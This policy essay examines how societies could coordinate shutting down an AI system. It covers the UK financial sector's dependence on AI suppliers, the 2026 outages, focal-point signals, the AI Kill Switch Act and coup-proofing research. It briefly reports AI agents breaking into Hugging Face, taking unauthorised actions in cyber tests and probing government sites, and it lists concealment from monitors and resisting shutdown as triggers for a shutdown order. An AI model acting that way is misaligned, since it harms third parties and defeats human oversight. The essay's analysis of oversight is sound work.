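British finance has some of the most detailed figures. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly ran the survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded. The table compares their answers with those from 2024. The 2024 cloud figure comes from the survey's previous edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

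| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems that come from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| The same share among systems that firms call highly material | 35% | 53% |
| Three largest providers' share of cloud relationships | 73% | 79% |

The rise from 35 to 53 per cent matters most here because it concerns the systems that firms would find hardest to lose. But the regulators warn against comparing the two figures directly, because different firms answered each time and the questions changed.

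Many firms also know little about the systems they buy. Of about 100 firms, only 24 per cent said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81 per cent said they relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. These figures are self-reported. A bank that doesn't know how its supplier's system works may not know what else would stop working if the supplier stopped providing it.

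A system can be widely used without being indispensable. In the British survey, 80 per cent of the firms that answered the full set of questions had AI agents, but only 2 per cent had agents that could start and finish actions with little human involvement. No more than 9 per cent expected to let agents make trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers within the next year. Most firms used agents to support decisions that people still make, and those people could presumably make them without the agents, though more slowly. However, 46 per cent had agents that carried out actions within fixed rules, and a firm that removed these would have to find someone to do the work.

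Sienicki and Sienicki make a related point about society as a whole. Handing decisions to AI does not by itself mean losing control, because people may still have the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A survey of how many firms use AI can't show whether people still have these.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created after the 2008 financial crisis, considers how critical an AI service is, how concentrated its suppliers are and how easily a firm could replace the service (FSB 2025). Concentration is probably the easiest of these to measure, but ease of replacement is the most directly relevant to a shutdown. The FSB reports that dependence on third parties is particularly hard to monitor because data are scarce and AI systems keep changing.

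Many firms already use more than one supplier of AI models. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76 per cent of financial firms used OpenAI's models and 57 per cent used Google's. These shares add up to 133 per cent, so at least 33 per cent of firms used both. Cloud services offer less protection because the three largest providers served more than 80 per cent of firms, and models from competing companies may run in the same data centre.

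A European Central Bank study similarly found that institutions could share a risk even if they used the same technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, one bank might use an AI system to score loans while another used the same system to detect fraud, and a shutdown would interrupt both.

Governments have been slower to act on these findings. A committee of the British parliament recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would bring them under the rules for key suppliers to the financial system. The Treasury replied that it was still gathering evidence, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Bank of England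 Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April the committee criticised the Treasury for not committing to the date.

### What recent outages disrupted

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) describes how ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. A routing error kept some people out of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex for 34 minutes, and a second disruption followed. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem for errors across several Claude models. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to affected "compute partners".

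Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, notes that AI outages are common but that it is unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to fail at once. The companies have identified no common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the timing was a coincidence or the three services shared a dependency that outsiders could not see. Either way, a firm that had signed up with two of them in case one failed could have lost both.

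The disruption on 23 November was narrower. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) recorded 78 minutes of problems, and Anthropic reported errors in both its most capable models and its cheaper ones. A firm whose backup was another Anthropic model would not have been well protected.

It is hard to tell from these events how much institutions would lose in a shutdown. Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*, counted more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT from the United States on 3 September, but a complaint could have come from a student with an essay due or from a bank that had stopped processing loans. The outages were also short, and users knew that the companies were trying to restore the service. Most could put their work aside and wait, so their situation was closer to the hospital's first hour than to its first week.

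### Papernot's argument and the case for fallbacks

Papernot warned that cutting off an AI system's computing power would also stop legitimate work, and called the costs of such a move "enormous". Each new task that an institution hands to AI adds to what a shutdown would interrupt. On this view, a shutdown that is tolerable today may be too disruptive in five years, even though the switch still works. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, told AFP that growing dependence is a more concrete risk than an AI system that develops a will of its own.

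One reply is that officials don't always have to cut off everything. Feldgoise and colleagues explain that officials could disconnect a single chip or a whole data centre, and that broader measures cause more disruption. If only one feature of a system is dangerous, stopping that feature may leave the rest of the hospital's work unaffected. A partial shutdown helps less if the suspected fault is in the model itself, because everything that uses the model is then suspect.

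Another reply is that institutions can prepare. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) argues that organisations need a plan for a shutdown, now that US politicians have introduced several bills on stopping dangerous AI systems. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, has asked financial firms and technology companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms". Bailey was mainly concerned with cyberattacks, but a bank that can keep operating through an attack on its AI supplier can probably keep operating through a shutdown too.

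The technology industry has proposed more choice of suppliers. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) reports that a November 2026 paper by the trade association techUK examines how greater competition in AI and cloud services could help British finance. The paper is about growth, and techUK represents companies that want to sell those services. Still, a bank already connected to a second supplier would lose less if the first one closed.

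How much a second supplier reduces downtime depends on what the two suppliers share. If each is unavailable 1 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year. If half of each one's failures come from a shared cloud provider, that rises to about 44 hours a year.

Substitute suppliers may also run out of spare capacity, but only when many customers switch at once. If three suppliers of equal size each use 80 per cent of their computing power and one closes, the other two have room for only half of its customers. Those customers may all have tested their fallbacks successfully, because each tested alone. Institutions that plan to use the same substitute would have to test it together or agree beforehand who gets priority.

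Fallbacks also cost money when nothing goes wrong. A hospital has to pay clerks to practise booking appointments, a job that a computer normally does, and a bank that keeps such staff has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Without a rule that applies to everyone, competition will tend to push institutions to drop their fallbacks. Laws that cover only the off switch don't solve this, because even with a perfect shutdown mechanism the hospital would still need another way to book appointments. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) note in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the EU's AI Act requires mechanisms for deactivating certain systems safely, though they consider it debatable how well these would work in practice.

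Papernot is probably right that embedding AI makes a shutdown more disruptive if nothing else changes, and the reply is right that institutions can reduce the disruption. It is unclear which effect is currently stronger. The British figures suggest that reliance on outside suppliers is growing, at least among firms' most important systems, but no comparable figures show how many firms could work for a week without those suppliers.

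### Leaving in stages

If there is time, institutions can withdraw gradually. The simplest way is for some to leave in January, others in February and so on. This gives rival suppliers time to add capacity, but it raises the early loss, *e*, for the institutions that leave first.

It might be better to withdraw the AI system one task at a time. All hospitals could stop using it for letters and summaries on one date, for ordering supplies on a second and for booking operations on a third. No hospital would be ahead of the others, and each would have time to rebuild its skills one department at a time. Staff would discover forgotten links between systems while most of the service was still working.

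The tasks easiest to take away from the system are often the least dangerous, so a staged shutdown designed to minimize disruption would leave it with its most sensitive powers until the end. Regulators who feared a serious accident would want to remove those powers first and accept more disruption. In an emergency there might be no time for stages, and institutions would have to rely on their existing fallbacks.

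### A replacement or a gap

A coup normally installs a successor. Soldiers who abandon a president can expect someone else to pay them next month, and when insiders rearrange the ruling coalition, much of the government carries on as before. Shutting down an AI system may leave nothing in its place. This makes it harder to recruit supporters for a shutdown, because institutions have to compare a service they know with doing without it, which none of them has experienced.

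If a hospital can move to a rival AI system within a few days, its loss from leaving alone, *c*, shrinks to the cost of switching, and it might leave without waiting for other institutions.

But switching to a rival doesn't remove the danger if the rival has the same fault. Martin reports that advanced models took unauthorised actions against outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. A bank that left one of these companies for another because of such an incident would have gone to the trouble of switching without escaping the problem. If most of the old system's customers chose the same new supplier, that supplier would also become harder to shut down than the old one had been.

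Other replacements carry less of this risk. A hospital could return to its older scheduling software, hire clerks, or run a small model on its own machines, where it can switch the model off itself. A substitute that has less in common with the old system is less likely to share its danger, but the hospital usually has to do more work to adopt it. If regulators are worried about a whole type of AI system, they will have to make these options affordable before the shutdown, because otherwise most institutions will choose the nearest rival.

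## Signals that could bring institutions to act at the same time

Even if every hospital and bank had an affordable substitute for the AI system, they would have to stop using the system at about the same time. People can sometimes settle on a time and place without discussing it, as Thomas Schelling found when he gave puzzles to his students and others.

### Schelling's experiments

Schelling asked students how they would meet a stranger in New York City the next day if neither could contact the other. Many said they would wait under the clock in Grand Central Station at noon, according to the American Economic Association. Noon stands out as a time, though it is no better for a meeting than 11.40. The choice of place depended on who was answering. The students came from New Haven, Connecticut, and trains from there arrive at Grand Central, so people from elsewhere might have picked another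 landmark.

When Schelling asked people to match each other's choice of heads or tails, 36 out of 42 said heads. Two people drawn at random from such a group would match about three times in four, but ten would all match only about one time in five. A shutdown is easier if it doesn't need everyone. If an operator would close after losing 60 per cent of its customers, it would close if 86 per cent of them, the share who said heads, picked the same date to leave.

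Schelling also tried a version in which one player earned more if both said heads and the other earned more if both said tails. Most players still said heads, including those who preferred tails, because they had no way to agree on anything else. A bank might likewise accept a shutdown date that suits hospitals better, as long as it is the date everyone has in mind.

Focal points can also be missing. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that they require features that both sides share and expect each other to respect. Human armies can agree to spare cities, but an AI system at war with humans might have no cities. Hospitals and banks have far more in common, but they might still think of different times to stop using an AI system. A hospital might think of a weekend, when it does few planned operations, and a bank of the end of a quarter, so someone may have to name a date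 for both.

### What could serve as a signal

A signal has to be public, so that each institution knows the others have seen it, and unambiguous, so that they all interpret it the same way. It should also be hard to fake and come early enough for them to prevent the harm.

| Possible signal | Public? | Unambiguous? | Hard to fake? | Early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible disaster | Yes | Often not, if the cause is unclear | Usually | No |
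| Measured limit crossed | Only if someone publishes the result | Yes, if people trust the measurement | Only if outsiders can check it | Yes, if the limit is low enough |
| Order from a court or regulator | Only if someone publishes it | Usually | Yes, if institutions can confirm it | Depends on what the law requires first |
| Fixed date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except in an emergency |
| Slowly mounting evidence | Partly | No | Varies | Yes, but nobody knows when to act |

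A disaster gets everyone's attention, but people may disagree about its cause. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes outages in November 2026 that affected Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN, among others. The outages increased public concern about AI and cyberattacks, but the Trump administration insisted they were unconnected, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said an investigation had ruled out a cyberattack. A hospital had no reason to expect other institutions to treat these outages as a signal to stop using any particular AI system.

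Disasters can still prompt people to act on plans they have already made. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Lieu and a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days later. Lieu's published draft is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, so the break-in could only have affected when they introduced the bill. Institutions with tested fallbacks could respond to a disaster just as quickly.

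If institutions set a measurable limit in advance, they don't have to wait for a disaster before acting, but someone has to decide whether the system has crossed it. OpenAI's internal safety policy defines a "Critical" level of risk at which the company had committed to pausing development. In July, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the Hugging Face break-in appeared to show that OpenAI's models had already reached this level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company determined on 7 August that a different model, the unreleased Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. The company published this on 18 August, and it told Fortune (2026) that Astra had no part in the break-in. The experts and the company therefore disagreed about when OpenAI had crossed its own limit, and the public waited 11 days to learn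 what the company had concluded. A limit would coordinate institutions better if an independent body measured the system and published the results at once.

A government order can work very quickly when one operator controls the system. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received the directive at 5.21 pm on 12 June 2026. The directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. The company cut off every customer from both models because, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script contacted Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9.59 pm, less than five hours after the directive arrived. Customers didn't have to coordinate, but they had almost no time to prepare.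 It helped that Anthropic's other models kept working and that the error message recommended one of them.

A fixed date gives institutions time to prepare and removes most of the early loss, *e*. But anyone can propose a date, and institutions will act on it only if they expect others to. A regulator's order, published in March and effective on 1 September, meets all the conditions in the table, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

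### Why slowly mounting evidence works badly

Suppose a regulator publishes a running count of dangerous incidents involving an AI system, and the count rises by one each month. Some institutions would consider the system too dangerous after 10 incidents and others only after 50, with the rest spread evenly in between. By month 30, half of them would privately want to stop using it. But month 30 looks much like month 29, so an institution that wants to stop has no reason to think the others will stop that month.

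Waiting can also make the next month's evidence less persuasive. If every institution stayed after 29 incidents, each may doubt that a 30th will make the others leave. The regulator could solve this by announcing beforehand that 30 incidents is the limit, so that every institution knows when to leave.

The incidents of 2026 followed a similar pattern. WGAU's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes OpenAI's second halt in three months. OpenAI agents had searched federal websites in unexpected ways, and several other companies had also disclosed incidents. Yet Giella found in November that Congress had made little progress towards new federal standards, despite strong interest in them.

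Slow evidence still gives institutions a reason to build fallbacks and makes them readier to believe a later announcement. But they need another signal to know when to act.

### Whose announcement people expect others to obey

In Singh's data, coups led from the top of the military succeeded far more often than coups led from the bottom, apparently because officers expect others to follow a general. A call to shut down an AI system should also work best when it comes from someone each institution expects the others to obey.

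Inside a company, the order to stop an AI system would normally come from the chief executive, although Sam Altman's dismissal and return at OpenAI showed that employees and investors may back the chief executive against the board. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that reduces the need for anyone senior to give the order. Automated monitors watch its more capable models whenever they use tools during training or testing. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

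Under this rule, people who want to continue a costly training run have to show that it is safe, whereas normally an engineer who wants to stop it would have to persuade others that it is dangerous. The deadline is also the same for everyone. Hall quotes Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, who says that companies without the right policies in place "have no prayer in a kill switch system". OpenAI's rule is a policy of that kind, but it mainly protects the company's own research. A pause under it delays a training run, while shutting down a service could stop a hospital from booking operations.

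Different institutions in a country follow different authorities, such as the health ministry for hospitals and the central bank or financial regulator for banks. If the central bank alone called for a shutdown, hospitals might assume that the call applied only to finance. If the health ministry and the central bank announced it jointly, hospitals and banks would each know that the other had received the same instruction.

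Authorities can also contradict each other. WGAU reports that in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for AI development to slow down. President Trump had just agreed with Chinese President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A bank deciding whether to prepare for a shutdown could reasonably have concluded that none was coming.

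Contradicting a call to leave an AI system can prevent a shutdown even if only some customers are persuaded to stay. Suppose 70 per cent of an operator's customers would follow a regulator's call to leave, and the operator would close after losing 60 per cent. If a minister tells them to stay and a fifth of that 70 per cent obey, only 56 per cent leave and the system keeps running. Customers who foresee this may also stay, so the share who leave could be much lower.

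When officers received conflicting orders during a coup, the order that they expected others to obey prevailed. In Spain in 1981, this was the king's order opposing the coup. Countries have no equivalent figure for AI, but their laws can specify in advance who has the authority to order a shutdown.

### The rules in December 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act would give this authority to the US secretary of homeland security. It would apply to systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their consent. The secretary could order a shutdown after determining that any of these had occurred outside structured testing:

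- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- unintended conduct by the system that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage
- a loss of control, in which the system pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

This would make an order clear, but it might come late because one of these events must have happened first. The Hugging Face break-in might not have counted, since Broadband Breakfast notes that it began inside a test with an unreleased model. Operators would have to notify users of an order where practicable, but the bill doesn't require advance warning. They would also have to report incidents to the department within 15 days. Lieu's bill would exempt nonpublic information in those reports from public-records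 laws, so hospitals might not hear about the incidents that led to an order.

The bill allows for less drastic measures. When there is credible evidence of risk, before any incident, a company might have to slow its system down, disable one capability or move dependent operations to a backup. The department must consider requiring companies to be able to take these steps, and must take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

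A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. That is far more than the smallest companies covered by the bill earn from their systems, but a company with annual revenue of $50 billion could pay it and keep operating. The department could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court, which might be the more serious threat.

Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January. In September, the Senate blocked a separate bill by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that would have required developers to install a shutdown mechanism. According to Giella, Bill Gates has objected that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and make themselves impossible to shut down, and he would prefer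 mandatory monitoring. His objection is a good reason to improve monitoring, which Kahana also recommends, but it doesn't settle who may order a company to stop, whether or not the company is willing.

State laws do less. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require an off switch. Congress may limit what states can add. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. One sponsor has since proposed letting states keep stricter rules.

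Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use the EU's AI Act to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Providers that don't comply risk fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider complied, hospitals in the EU would all lose the model without having to coordinate, while customers elsewhere could go on using it.

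The UK government has refused to create a comparable power. Members of the House of Lords had asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The Cabinet Office replied that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). The government reasoned that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it kept running elsewhere, according to a BBC report cited by Slashdot (2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

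This argument is strong when the danger is an attack, because a system abroad could still reach British computers. It is much weaker when the danger comes from using the system. If an AI system is giving hospitals unsafe advice, disconnecting British hospitals protects British patients even if the system keeps running in other countries.

The British government has since sought other powers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October intended to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Inspections could supply evidence for a shutdown, but someone would still need the authority to order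 one.

In December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). If other governments reason the same way, each may wait for the rest, as the hospital waits for the bank. No authority can order them all to act.

### The norm against coups

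Legal powers work partly because people expect others to respect them. In the Democracy Paradox interview, Singh described how such an expectation can develop, using the international norm against coups. Singh said that people did not generally regard coups as illegitimate until about the 1970s, and military rulers openly argued that they would govern better than civilians. Over the next three decades, governments and international lenders increasingly suspended aid after coups, and regional organisations suspended the affected countries' membership.

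Coups became less common after the Cold War, which may reflect a norm against them, but Singh acknowledges other possible causes, such as superpowers no longer encouraging them. Singh finds it more telling that coup leaders now tend to deny having carried out a coup and promise to restore democracy soon. They do this at the height of their power, when they could say what they liked, so they must be worried about how others will react. The norm still fails at times, as in Burkina Faso, which had two coups within eight months in 2022.

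In Singh's view, the norm "binds us through our expectations". An officer who doesn't care about democracy may still refuse to join a coup because he expects foreign governments to cut off aid and expects other officers to foresee this. A norm of obeying lawful shutdown orders could work similarly. A hospital that thought an order was mistaken might still disconnect because it expected other hospitals to do so, and expected its patients and insurers to object if it didn't. In the model, such a norm raises *g*, the loss from staying connected when the shutdown succeeds. A norm against interrupting essential services would have the opposite effect, because it would raise *c*.

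Singh also warns that a norm against all coups could protect dictators. He proposes that the norm protect only elected civilian leaders, and that other countries press for democratic government after a coup instead of the old ruler's return. A norm about shutdowns needs a similar condition, or it would help anyone who could issue an order. Anthropic proposed such a condition while complying with the June directive. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe AI systems, but only through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The company had little choice about complying, but its public acceptance of the principle may be an early sign of such a norm.

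### How hard coordination has to be

Vermeer's view that incentives discourage using a switch suggests that these powers might go unused. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, is more hopeful about the related problem of getting AI developers to stop building more dangerous systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have all warned of huge risks while continuing to build such systems. Grace asks what would prevent them from pausing if they talked and all decided they wanted to. They have the wealth and skill to persuade others and to work out how to verify a pause. China's leader would also have to agree, but Grace sees no obvious reason why he couldn't be persuaded.

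Events five months later supported part of this argument. Hall reports that when Amodei called for slower AI progress in September 2026, Musk and Altman quickly agreed in public. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman had already raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting, and notes that the companies might struggle to reach a consensus. A few well-known people can evidently make their wishes common knowledge within days.

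Public agreement would not be enough if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Vermeer's point about competitive costs suggests they may be. Grace assumes the companies could find a way to verify and police a pause but doesn't explain how. The pauses OpenAI announced in August and September were its own decisions and did not depend on its rivals. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom says in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that market pressure will partly determine how long OpenAI's effort lasts.

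Companies that pause together also need a signal for when to resume. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in the same article that a company should have enough time to meet a safety standard, rather than a fixed delay. A standard makes sense for safety, but rivals might disagree about whether a company has met it, which couldn't happen with a fixed date.

Grace's argument is about a handful of leaders who can telephone each other, so it applies best to shutdowns that a few operators could carry out. It is less useful for thousands of hospitals and banks that have to guess what the others will do. But if the operators agreed to stop, these institutions would not need to coordinate a shutdown, though they would still have to cope with losing the system.

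### False alarms and abuse

Any signal that can stop an AI system can also stop it by mistake. Suppose a daily test gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of days, and a real emergency happens once every ten years. The test would give three or four false alarms a year, or about 37 for every real emergency. OpenAI can tolerate many false alarms because a brief pause in training does it little harm. If each alarm disconnected every hospital from the AI system, the shutdowns might do more harm than the system would.

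The evidence needed should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If a pause does 1 unit of harm and an accident would do 1,000, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of an accident exceeds 0.1 per cent. If a shutdown does 200 units of harm, the chance has to exceed 20 per cent. Mark Nitzberg told Hall that people may have to decide before they have all the information, so they will sometimes be wrong even if they follow this rule.

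The June directive may have been a false alarm. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed what it believed was the underlying report and found that other companies' models could do the same things. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government had not published its own evidence. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

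Institutions that lived through a false alarm may respond more slowly to the next shutdown order. This matters little if the operator can cut them off anyway, as Anthropic did. It matters more when each institution has to disconnect itself, because a hospital that expects the regulator to reverse its decision within three weeks may wait.

Whoever controls a switch might use it to punish a company or favour its competitors. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not disclosed the June order, its reasons or its legal basis. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, so some people speculated that the government was targeting the company. Because of the secrecy, outsiders could not tell whether this was true. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models*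 (2026) calls this use of export control law unprecedented and reports doubts about whether the government can decide who may use an AI system. A company that fears such an order might give in to unrelated demands even if no official issues one.

The AI Kill Switch Act would provide some protection against this. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Keeping the order in force avoids contradictory instructions during an emergency, but it could also leave a wrongful order in place for days or longer.

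Another safeguard is to require more than one authority to agree. Suppose that a regulator, a court and a technical agency each recognise a real emergency 90 per cent of the time and mistakenly see an emergency in 5 per cent of other cases. If any two of them can order a shutdown, they will catch about 97 per cent of real emergencies and act wrongly in only about 0.7 per cent of other cases. Requiring all three to agree would almost eliminate wrongful shutdowns, but they would miss more than a quarter of real emergencies. These figures assume that the three judge independently, but in practice they would probably rely on much of the same evidence, which the operator may have supplied.

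## How incumbents protect themselves against removal

A clear and lawful order to shut down an AI system may still fail if some of those who must carry it out would lose from it. Rulers who fear coups deliberately create groups that would lose if the ruler were removed. They set up presidential guards, secret police, militias and other armed forces outside the army's chain of command, a practice called counterbalancing. This is one form of coup-proofing, which means anything a ruler does to make a coup harder or give plotters more to lose. Jin's *Coup-proofing* lists other forms, including purging disloyal officers, cutting military spending and giving the defence and interior ministries to relatives and loyalists.

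### Why rival forces make coups fail

The political scientist Erica De Bruin has studied counterbalancing across countries and in individual coups. In *Preventing Coups d’état* (2018), she finds that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. Her later book uses more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to describe the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). De Bruin includes rulers who fell as well as those who stayed in power. Many earlier studies looked only at rulers who had counterbalanced and stayed in power, which made it hard to tell whether the rival forces had kept them there.

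Rival forces could hinder a coup by making it harder to organise. Commanders in a single army meet all the time without arousing suspicion, but the head of a presidential guard and an army general rarely meet, so they have few chances to plot together. Alternatively, the guard may have its own reason to fight. It owes its position to the ruler, and the plotters can't convincingly promise to keep it. Once in power, they would have good reason to disband an armed force that might restore the old ruler.

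De Bruin compared these explanations in sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, the threat of resistance mattered much more often than the difficulty of coordinating. The book's examples include Morocco under King Hassan II, Panama under Manuel Noriega and Kenya under Daniel arap Moi. Jin gives a more recent example from Gabon, where forces that normally answer to the interior minister, such as the national gendarmerie, helped defeat a lieutenant's coup in 2019. Sixteen cases can show which motives were common, but not how much each one changed the odds.

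This limits where Singh's account applies. In the earlier example of two officers, the one who favoured the president still preferred joining a successful coup (1 point) to fighting it (0). If that officer commands a guard that the plotters would disband, joining a successful coup is also worth 0, so the officer never gains by joining, however certain the coup is to succeed. A broadcast that convinces the rest of the army that the coup will succeed may leave the guard as determined to resist as before.

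### Why rival forces do not deter attempts

De Bruin finds that rulers who counterbalance the military with other security forces face no fewer coup attempts, although those attempts are less likely to succeed. Creating a new security force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. De Bruin argues that this happens because officers resent losing money and status to a rival force, and some respond by attempting a coup.

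The kind of force a leader creates seems to matter. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba built up paramilitary police and stayed in power. Kwame Nkrumah created a presidential guard in Ghana and Modibo Keïta developed a popular militia in Mali, but soldiers overthrew both leaders. Across all the countries studied, new militias and new intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt in the next year, while new presidential guards and militarised police have no statistically significant effect. Ghana's experience with its guard may therefore have been unusual.

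De Bruin acknowledges another possible explanation for the rise in attempts, as The Strategy Bridge notes. Rulers may create new forces because they sense that a coup is coming, in which case the attempt would have happened even without those forces. The data cannot rule this out.

Rival forces can also make a coup more violent. The Dominican Republic's 1963 coup was bloodless, while its 1965 coup grew into a civil war. De Bruin finds that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but that armed rivals to the military make civil war more likely. In Singh's account, officers usually stop fighting when they see which side is winning, but a force that expects to be disbanded has less reason to stop.

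### Studies that disagree

Other researchers have found different effects. In *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) studied the years 1975 to 1999 and found that dividing the military makes coup attempts less likely until a country has about two equally strong forces, after which further division makes them more likely. They expected the same pattern for the success of coups but found no robust support for it. Jin also describes a 2012 study by Jonathan Powell whose results depended on how he measured counterbalancing.

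| Study | Measure | Effect on coup attempts | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Bruin | Forces outside military command | No reduction, and a rise after a new force | Less likely |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Balance between rival military organisations | Fewest with about two equal forces | No robust effect |
| Powell | Number of effective ground combat forces | None found | None found |
| Powell | Presence of paramilitary forces | Fewer | Less likely |

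De Bruin finds an effect where Böhmelt and Pilster do not, and they find one where she does not. The two studies cover different periods and measure different things, since a country can have a large presidential guard without having two equal armies. A reviewer of De Bruin's book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo wanted to see how her results on coup success would change with other measures of counterbalancing. Until someone makes that comparison, the finding that rival forces help defeat coups is plausible but not settled.

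Baker and colleagues find that coup-proofing is associated with weaker governments. This association is statistically significant in only some versions of their model. They suggest that governments in danger may adopt coup-proofing to make up for their weakness. They assume that coup-proofing doesn't change what people hope to gain from a coup. That assumption is wrong if new forces provoke resentful officers, as De Bruin argues.

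### When rulers counterbalance

If a new force can provoke a coup, a ruler has to choose carefully when to create one. According to Jin, some researchers think rulers protect themselves when the risk of a coup is rising, while others think they do so when the risk is low, because the army is then less able to retaliate.

A failed coup may give a dictator an opportunity to divide the security forces, a practice called counterbalancing. Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, argues that dictators are more likely to do this after surviving a coup. Kyzym compares changes in counterbalancing in countries that had a failed coup with changes in other countries, and finds a moderate but statistically significant increase. Sierra Leone and Turkey illustrate the argument.

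Foreign and domestic enemies complicate the choice, because a ruler may need a capable army to defeat them. In the usual theory, rulers put coup-proofing first unless they face a strong threat from outside the regime. Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* adds that an army can betray a ruler without staging a coup, by refusing to put down an uprising.

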